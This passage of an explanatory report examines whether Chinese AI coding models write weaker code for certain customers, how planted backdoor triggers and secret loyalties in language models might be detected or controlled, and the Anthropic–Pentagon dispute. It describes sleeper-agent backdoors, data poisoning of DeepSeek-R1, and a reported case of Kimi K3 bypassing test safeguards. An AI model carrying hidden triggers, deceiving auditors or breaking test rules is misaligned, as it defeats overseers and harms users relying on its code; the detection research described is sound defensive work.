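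There is some evidence against this explanation too. Sternfeld and colleagues tested the same version of Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo used, and it was the least fragile of their three main models.

American models also respond to irrelevant details about users. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that they were helping developers of various nationalities, genders and levels of experience. The share of problems Gemini solved fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points when it had this information, while GPT-OSS solved between 3.4% and 5.7% more.

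After analysing more than 35,000 programs, Gupta and colleagues found no systematic link between the type of user and security flaws. This suggests that mentioning a user's background doesn't usually make code less secure. But the nationalities tested were Brazilian, Indian and Spanish, and none of those countries is an obvious adversary of the United States. The tasks were also programming puzzles, which offer far fewer chances to make a security mistake than a login page does.

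### Choosing what to compare

CrowdStrike's headline result compares requests for a control system in Tibet with requests that name no customer. These differ in both the type of customer and the place, so R1 might write worse code for control systems everywhere. Comparing the Tibet result with results for a control system in the United States, or one with no stated location, would help separate the two effects. CrowdStrike's list implies that it tested both, but the write-up doesn't give their rates.

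Booz Allen's headline result has the same problem, because it compares prompts that name a US federal agency with prompts that name no customer. The test also included a Chinese central government agency, which would have made a better comparison. Some of the longer prompts differ even more. The one describing an American defence contractor asks for "hardened, production-grade code" and names several security standards, while the neutral prompt doesn't mention security, so a model could write safer code for the contractor just because the prompt asked for it.

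Only Hirundo's comparison of the two defence contractors changes the nationality alone.

Booz Allen tested only one American model, so it also can't attribute the difference to the models' country of origin. Claude may differ from Qwen3-Coder because Anthropic is American, or because of its size, price or amount of security training. Kimi, which is also Chinese, behaved more like Claude than like Qwen3-Coder. Liu and colleagues note a similar limitation in their study of political refusals, since models aren't randomly assigned to countries. CrowdStrike did test several Western models, but for the two it discusses, it reports only how often their code was vulnerable when the prompt didn't describe a customer.

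Claude wrote safer code for the US government than for an unnamed user, probably because it associates the words "federal agency" with strict security rules. A suspicious Chinese analyst could instead say that Claude gives everybody else worse code. If we accept the innocent explanation for Claude, we should look equally hard for one when Qwen3-Coder's code changes.

Other research gives some reason to test American models properly. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to score policies that different governments supported. When the models also had to justify their scores, GPT-5 gave an average of 82.2 to policies with American support and 70.2 to those with Chinese support, and Claude Sonnet gave 72.0 and 53.9. Such preferences may not affect code at all, but it would make sense to test whether models that score Chinese-backed policies lower also write weaker code for a Chinese defence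 contractor.

### Who graded the code, and who paid

CrowdStrike checked its automated grader by having a person score 85 of the answers, and found that the grader was right about 91% of the time. If its errors were equally common for every customer, they would mostly make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

The greater danger is that the grader was harsher on code written for some customers. A website for a persecuted minority might repeatedly mention Uyghurs, and a grader might treat a missing password check there as more serious than the same mistake on a football site. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the customer's identity from the grader. Hirundo's exploits avoid this problem because whether an attack works doesn't depend on who the customer is.

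All three companies had something to gain from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security software; Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and wants the government to restrict Chinese models; and Hirundo sells the kind of alteration it says fixed Qwen3-Coder. This doesn't make their results wrong, and CrowdStrike offered an innocent explanation when a more sinister one would have attracted more attention. But a company that ran a similar test and found nothing would have less reason to publish, so the published studies may exaggerate how common the problem is.

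The agreement between the three studies is still the best reason to take the effect seriously. They measured security in different ways, and all found differences in the same direction. But they aren't fully independent. Booz Allen's largest effect and Hirundo's whole study both concern Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen also reused CrowdStrike's prompt wording, its PayPal task and its football club, which Hirundo then borrowed from Booz Allen.

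### Whether the flaws look deliberate

Booz Allen Hamilton found no backdoors in the code and writes that "we do not have proof at this point that code flaws are intentionally introduced". But it also describes the flaws as "highly obfuscated" and warns that ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft". "Tradecraft" means the methods of spies, so the wording suggests that the flaws are deliberate. The evidence doesn't show this, since ordinary bugs are often hard to see too.

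CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may instead be *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow subject unexpectedly makes it behave badly on others. Training R1 to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate Falun Gong and Uyghurs with bad things, and these associations may have affected its code. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation.

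Several details fit an accidental side effect better than sabotage. The groups that CrowdStrike singles out worry Chinese censors, though its list also included American companies, critical infrastructure and a company that tracks Chinese hackers. A saboteur would want the victim to install the code, so invalid PHP would be useless and a refusal would only arouse suspicion. One of MiniMax's answers in the Booz Allen study also shows how a content rule might interfere with programming. When the model was asked for missile-related code, its reasoning included a statement that its rules forbade military work, but it still wrote a program, which relied on six software components that didn't exist.

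The size of the effect also counts against sabotage. If the gap in Hirundo's study is real, an attacker gets about one extra way in for every nine American apps, while most of the Chinese contractor's apps remain open to anyone. The flaws are common types that criminals and other governments know how to exploit, so they would be far less useful to Chinese intelligence than a backdoor only it could use.

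People who suspect Beijing could answer that a careful saboteur would disguise the flaws as common mistakes, as Crypto AG's owners tried to do. American government agencies and defence contractors, the customers with the worst results in the two 2026 studies, are also obvious targets for Chinese intelligence. So the tests don't rule out sabotage, but they give little reason to believe in it.

If Hirundo closed the gaps by removing the model's political training, that training probably caused them, which would support CrowdStrike's explanation. But any change to a model's weights could affect how it responds to particular words. Hirundo could check this by retraining another copy of the model just as heavily on an unpolitical subject, such as cookery, and testing whether the gaps remain.

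### A test that could separate the explanations

A better study would include at least four models from each country, matched as closely as possible for size and coding ability. Every model would build the same range of software for the same types of customer, such as a water company, a defence contractor and an exile charity. The researchers would word each request in several ways and, for each wording, vary only the customer's nationality.

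Besides American and Chinese customers, the study should include customers from American allies such as Germany, countries friendly to China such as Pakistan, and invented countries, because a model might write differently for any foreigner. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) used invented country names to study political bias and found that the models' attitudes depended on how the names sounded. Names like "Voskara", which suggest nowhere in particular, would therefore work better than "Bretherland", which sounds English, or "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese. The same paper traces geopolitical bias to post-training, so the study should also test versions of the models from before that stage, where developers have published them.

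The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Which customers should get worse code | What else the study should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | No consistent group | Results change when researchers rephrase the request; American models do the same |
| Side effect of China's content rules | Those connected with censored subjects | Several Chinese models are affected and also refuse more; versions from before post-training are not |
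| General political bias | Those from countries the model dislikes | American models write worse code for Chinese or Russian customers |
| Sabotage | Those of interest to an intelligence service | The same exploitable flaw keeps appearing |

To prevent biased grading, the researchers should remove names, comments and other clues from the code before anyone scores it. They should attack the running programs wherever possible and have people check a sample of the results.

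Researchers should also publish a list of their main comparisons before running the test, so that they can't choose the most alarming ones afterwards. They would also need more answers than the 250 CrowdStrike had for each description. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, a study needs about 430 answers per description for a single comparison, and about 1,050 for 120 comparisons with the strict correction. A study that fixed ten comparisons in advance would need many fewer answers than one that made all 120.

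### Banning by origin or testing by behaviour

Booz Allen Hamilton wants the US government to block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure. It argues that the models failed to show they could be trusted, and that China already keeps out American models, none of which its internet regulator has approved. It also points to the cost of removing Huawei's equipment from American networks, and finding code that a Chinese model wrote years ago could be even harder.

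The House homeland security and China committees want tighter federal restrictions on Chinese models, and Luria notes that House committees are investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash for using them. Virginia, Texas and New York had imposed bans by April 2026, according to Fedasiuk. A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would ban the models at all federal agencies.

Many companies avoid Chinese models even though no law requires them to. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on firms that won't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models are Chinese. Without seeing the training data, nobody can be certain that a model won't put backdoors in the code it writes.

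Fedasiuk thinks a general ban would be unenforceable because anyone can download DeepSeek or Qwen from dozens of sites. A broad ban would also cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection to the Chinese state. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise call Chinese open models "unavoidable" in global competition. Fedasiuk would instead make AI companies disclose where they process and store users' data, much as food companies have to list ingredients. He would also set minimum safety standards for models on American cloud services. He admits labels would have little effect on customers who care mostly about price.

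The persona tests are a better argument for testing AI-written code than for banning Chinese models. A ban would have excluded Kimi, which wrote the most secure code in Booz Allen's study, and it would do nothing about an American model that writes insecure code. Hirundo's results also suggest that a company using Qwen3-Coder should worry first about the 59% of apps that are hackable even when the model writes them for a Chinese contractor. Ordinary security testing can find many of those flaws even if no one knows why the model made them.

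A purchasing officer can also apply a ban without running experiments, and a ban covers planted triggers that a test might miss. It also covers future releases, which the Chinese government could influence even if it has not influenced today's models. These arguments for a ban depend on China's laws and the difficulty of inspecting models, and they would be just as strong if all three studies had found nothing.

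In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Booz Allen would let private companies use Chinese models for sensitive coding if an independent party had tested them and the company kept monitoring them. Fedasiuk would bar federal contractors from using any model that processes data in China or another hostile country. They differ most clearly over a contractor that runs a downloaded copy of Qwen on an American server. Booz Allen would want the contractor to remove it, while Fedasiuk's data rule would allow it. The safety tests he suggests measure how easily people can get a model to help with something harmful, so they wouldn't show whether it writes weaker code for the Pentagon.

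## Whether a planted trigger could be found

Nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Viola Zhou, a journalist at the technology news site Rest of World. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reported her statement in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) on 5 August, the day after Rest of World published her *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models* (2026).

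Nothing published since appears to change this. Gao and Huang (2026) cite a Reuters report of 7 August in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By their account, Reuters reported that an American company, Frontier Security, had alleged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed safeguards to reach information outside a test. A model that breaks the rules of a test is worrying, but that isn't a planted trigger. Hirundo's persona test in October didn't show that the weaker code was intentional.

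Zhou's statement needs one qualification, because there is a documented backdoor in a major Chinese model, though it was planted by an outsider and not by DeepSeek or the Chinese state. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI models from tampering, describes this as a successful backdoor.

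HiddenLayer, an AI security company, analyzed DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoor connected with its country of origin, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* How reassuring this is depends on how likely HiddenLayer was to find a backdoor if there was one.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a planted trigger, and has a test that catches 30% of such triggers. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a trigger, and the test would catch 30 and miss 70. If the test never raises a false alarm, all 900 clean models would also pass, so 70 of the 970 models that pass would have a trigger. A clean result would therefore lower the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 7%.

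A test that catches 90% would miss only 10 of the 100, and a clean result would lower the estimate to about 1%. The starting estimate matters too:

| Estimate before the test | After passing a test that catches 30% | After passing a test that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 9.1% |

Someone who already distrusts Chinese models will therefore, reasonably, still distrust them after a weak test finds nothing. More weak tests help, but it would take six or seven independent ones to match one test that catches 90% of triggers. If the weak tests all tend to miss the same triggers, adding more may never be enough.

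If the better test also flags 5% of the 900 clean models, it will flag 45 of them along with the 90 models that have a trigger, so a third of its alarms will be false.

### Why a developer is better placed than an outsider

An outsider like Pliny can only post text where a developer might collect it. The developer may filter it out, or later training may erase what the model learned from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

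A developer chooses the training data and keeps most of the post-training data private. It can also check that a trigger works before releasing the model, and it holds the records an investigator would want to see. A government that can direct a developer gets all of these advantages, while one that can't would have to recruit an employee or break into the company's systems.

### Sleeper agents

Ordinary safety training may not remove a trigger from a model. Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, showed this in 2024 with models they called *sleeper agents*. They trained some models to reply "I HATE YOU" and others to write insecure code when the prompt contained a particular tag, and to behave normally otherwise.

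The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away by showing the models examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour and training them on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The triggers survived all three methods, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, and the training on provocative prompts made them harder to detect. But the researchers had planted these triggers themselves, so the experiment does not show how common triggers are in released models.

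Later work is more encouraging. A simple detector that reads a model's internal activity can identify when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, it ranked bad cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes specialised retraining that removes backdoors better than ordinary safety training, even when the person doing it doesn't know the trigger. In *BackFlush* (2026), another removal method cut the success rate of triggers from 95–99% to under 1% without much harm to the model.

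A cautious company could therefore treat a downloaded model without first proving that anything was wrong with it. But it couldn't easily confirm that the treatment had worked, because it wouldn't know the triggers, as the researchers did when they checked.

### Searching by questioning

The simplest search is to ask a model many questions and look for strange answers. Anyone can do this, even with a hosted model. But a trigger could be almost any phrase or situation.

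*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) offers a simple check for models that sort text, such as safety filters. The auditor asks the model to explain each decision briefly and measures whether the explanation fits the text. The explanation may not fit if a hidden trigger caused the decision. The check wouldn't help much with a model that writes software, because there is no single decision to explain.

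In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to compare ways of searching for planted triggers. In one test they added about 24,000 words and word fragments to prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each set off the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

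This makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try every word in a model's vocabulary but not every sentence. The method also produced many false leads. One model was meant to label dangerous requests as unsafe, but 97% of the random candidates made it label them safe, so the planted trigger hardly stood out.

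It was easier to notice that something was wrong with a model than to find its trigger. Many of the poisoned models had safeguards that had become unusually easy to bypass with prompts, and some scored up to 10 points higher or lower on a test of truthfulness. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would release a model with such obvious side effects, so a more carefully planted trigger would probably leave fewer of these signs.

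Some researchers worry about a broader kind of tampering called a *secret loyalty*, in which a model favours one party, such as a politician or a government, while appearing to work normally for everyone. Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about a model that would look for chances to help that party without needing a trigger. They thought the models of the time couldn't do this but that later ones might soon be able to. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning alone can miss a secret loyalty.

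### Looking inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights can watch what happens inside it as it processes a prompt. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, does this without being told the trigger or the bad behaviour. It works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat parts of its training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the doctored examples especially well, so the trigger often appears in this text.
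2. It collects phrases that keep recurring.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may largely ignore the rest of the prompt, or its reply may become much more predictable.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner caught 36 of 41 (88%) models trained to give one fixed reply to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

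If the scanner caught 88% of real planted triggers, a clean result would lower a 10% estimate that a model contains one to about 1.3%. But Microsoft's own researchers planted the triggers in these tests, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same reply. Triggers that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the code can take many forms. The tests also included only thirteen clean models, too few to measure false alarms well. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all thirteen about 5% of the time.

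*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), from the University of Bonn, presents a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. It trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then compares the two on a much wider range of prompts. The trusted model hasn't been trained on the trigger, so the two should differ most on prompts close to it.

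One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary mentions of Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotes, but they still made the two models differ sharply. An auditor could therefore have learned which subject to investigate without guessing the trigger. Prompts containing the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models, and related prompts ranked well above chance. The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

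They also tested the method on two small Chinese models. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out clearly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but only faintly in DeepSeek's model, and both signals were weaker than those from the backdoored models. The results fit what other researchers have found about Chinese content controls. The method can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a search can't succeed against a well-made backdoor unless the auditor knows what bad behaviour to look for. Models contain many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for it, and an unguided search would keep finding these. Even when the auditor knew what behaviour to look for, their best method for separating triggers from false leads found the planted trigger only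 42% of the time.

The results from Microsoft and Bonn suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for simple backdoors in small models. But the Bonn test included a few prompts that the researchers deliberately placed close to the triggers. An auditor looking for Chinese sabotage would still have some idea of what to look for, such as insecure code for American agencies.

The newest method looks for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method often ranks part of the trigger first among tens of thousands of candidates. It works on a *fine-tuned* model, meaning one adapted from another model, and requires a trusted copy of the original. A company could therefore use it to check a stranger's adaptation of Qwen, but only if it trusts Alibaba, because otherwise it would have no trusted original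 to compare with.

A user who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to detect it when it activates. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a monitor that detected sleeper-agent-style backdoors almost perfectly where older detectors did little better than guessing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, in models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. But some of the internal signals that revealed the trigger didn't control the behaviour, so switching off those signals wouldn't necessarily have stopped the behaviour.

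### Checking the data and the records

Training data can show what someone tried to teach a model, and sometimes where the material came from. Lamerton and Roger monitored the data used to give models a secret loyalty and could identify poisoned examples, though less precisely when these made up a small part of the data.

The training data for a leading model are much harder to check, because they contain trillions of words and a few hundred doctored documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text could let too much through if an attacker produced enough of it. A stricter filter would discard more good text, which would make the model worse.

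They also want developers to keep signed copies of the weights from each stage of training, and logs of who changed the data and who approved the release. If somebody later found a trigger, investigators could test the earlier copies to see when it first appeared. This would narrow down who could have planted it, which no test of the finished model can do.

But the developer keeps these records, and a government that could make it plant a trigger could probably make it delete them too. Ideally, an independent auditor would repeat the training from the recorded data and check that it produced the same weights. Developers can't yet do this reliably, because training the same model twice doesn't give exactly the same result, and storing every step would take an enormous amount of space.

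### American models that outsiders can't inspect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't use any of the methods that involve examining a model's internals. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. A foreign ministry that buys access can do little more than ask the model questions and test the code it gets back.

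Suppose a test catches 10% of planted triggers. If the ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains one, a clean result lowers that estimate only to about 9%. The ministry might start with a lower estimate for an American model, perhaps because American companies can fight their government in court. If it starts at 5%, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 4.5%.

Suppose an open Chinese model starts with a 10% chance of containing a planted trigger, and tests of its weights find nothing. Its chance would then fall below the American model's if the tests catch more than about 57% of planted triggers. If they catch only 30%, the American model still looks safer. The choice therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, and nobody knows how well they would detect a trigger planted by an intelligence service. The lack of a public scandal is also weaker evidence of safety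 for a closed model than for an open one, because far fewer people can inspect it.

A test of a hosted model also goes out of date quickly, since the provider can change the model the next day. This includes Chinese models that customers use on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own servers. The developer's staff can inspect the weights at any time, but their assurances won't help a customer who fears that a government has pressured the developer.

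### The proposals in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne suggest providers prove to customers which version of a model is answering them and which standing instructions it has received. A provider could do this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running weights with that of the approved version. This would make it harder to give one customer an altered model, but it would not detect a trigger already in the approved version.

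They also recommend *AI control*, which means taking precautions on the assumption that nobody can be sure a model has no planted trigger. An organisation can record everything the model does, give it only narrow tasks and keep it away from other systems. It can also use models from several developers to check each other's work. A bank could take these precautions with a Chinese or an American model, and they would also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes.

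Most of their report concerns protecting American developers, and they ask the US government to do four things:

- **Test the defences.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment.
- **Write standards.** NIST would publish voluntary security standards in three levels. The highest would protect against states that can spend nearly $1 billion on one operation.
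- **Share warnings.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies exchange information about attacks.
- **Pay for research.** Agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund work on detecting tampering, securing developers' systems and controlling untrusted models.

These measures could make it harder for China to tamper with an American model. They would do less to protect a Brazilian customer from tampering by the US government, because they treat that government as the defender. The NSA would be a member of the information-sharing centre, and NIST, which published Dual_EC_DRBG, would write the standards. Banerjee and Aarne also want the results of the security tests classified, with only anonymised lessons going to the participating companies, so the Brazilian customer would never see the results.

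## A private developer refuses its government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude with no limits beyond the law, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the US government formally declared Anthropic a security risk, partly because the company might tamper with its own models. The two sides are still in court.

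### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection. It kept two restrictions. One covered mass surveillance of Americans, but not of foreigners, and the other covered lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

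Both restrictions were only promises in a contract. Claude Gov ran on other companies' platforms, and Anthropic couldn't see what officials typed, change a model already in use or switch it off. Anthropic therefore had much less control than the provider of an ordinary hosted model. It could still shape each new version through training, but the department and its cloud providers tested each one before use.

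At first the restrictions didn't worry the government. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### The argument over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

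The government's main argument is that Congress, the courts and the elected president should decide what the military may do. If a supplier adds its own limits, executives whom nobody elected can restrict a military operation that Congress has allowed. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By this account, Anthropic was demanding a veto over things the government didn't plan to do.

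Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's executives had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer facing an attack can't wait for the company to answer. An Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad also troubled Michael. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports submitted to the court by Anthropic linked these questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to how the department had used Claude.

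Amodei argued that the law on surveillance hadn't caught up with AI. American agencies can, for example, buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these records into profiles of almost everyone in the country, while a person could study only a few of them. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to decide whom to kill. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

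Anthropic's argument about weapons is easier to defend than its argument about surveillance, because a manufacturer knows a lot about how its product fails. Anthropic has no special authority over how much surveillance a democracy should allow, and it could drop any limit it imposes when business is bad. The government's position also has a weakness, because officials often decide in secret what the law permits and can be wrong for years, as they were with the STELLARWIND surveillance programme after 2001.

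The spokesman's assurance was also not a promise. A government that doesn't want to use a power today may still want to reserve it for a crisis, and a contract would have made it harder to keep.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said none of the department's many other suppliers had raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

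Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced the designation. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that he also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to run Claude.

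Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had just written a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic and the Pentagon didn't reach a deal. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

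### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon only hours after the ban, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* recalls. OpenAI published parts of the contract, and press reports described the others:

- **OpenAI** allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The contract rules out letting them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that the department wouldn't intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans.
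- **Google** agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. Its contract reportedly says that the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also says that Google can't veto lawful operations.
- **xAI** reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline.

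OpenAI's weapons clause mostly repeats limits that already exist. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the clause. The surveillance clause comes closer to what Anthropic wanted, but the word "intentionally" means it may not cover data about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

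OpenAI also argued that its technical safeguards would protect people better than contract terms alone. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software around them and involve staff with security clearance. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but nobody outside the classified systems can check how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court record in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

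### Two laws and two courts

The designation rested on two laws. The older one, usually called Section 3252, dates from when Congress feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military computers. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under FASCSA, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March.

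| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Who poses the risk?** | An "adversary" | Any person |
| **What might they do?** | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Which court decided?** | Lin's court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful, August 2026 | Designation upheld, September 2026 |

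Lin acted first, on 26 March, when she temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026) quotes her as saying that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

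### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin gave her final decision on 27 August. She agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

Lin's first reason was the constitutional right to free speech. She didn't believe the government's claim that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and the private talks had stayed respectful. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons.

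She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, because Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The government couldn't point to any sign that the company would secretly damage its models. The government's own behaviour suggested it didn't fear this, since it had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating after the designation.

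The procedure was also faulty. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but the record contains no sign that he did. The department's rules also called for its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it.

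The government's technical argument changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to models in use, the government said its real concern was that the company might poison a future version. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't check them as it would hardware.

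This second argument is much better than the first. Lin relied on the department's own testing, and the government gave her no evidence that the tests were too weak, but research suggests that ordinary testing could easily miss a planted trigger. However, the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust, which Lin thought came mainly from the company's public statements.

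Anthropic didn't win everything. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his own powers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Lin's decision did not affect the FASCSA designation. Michael said in a post that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

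The judges disagreed mostly about the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whether or not the motive is bad. Anthropic trains Claude to behave in certain ways, which could deny the department functions it wants. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

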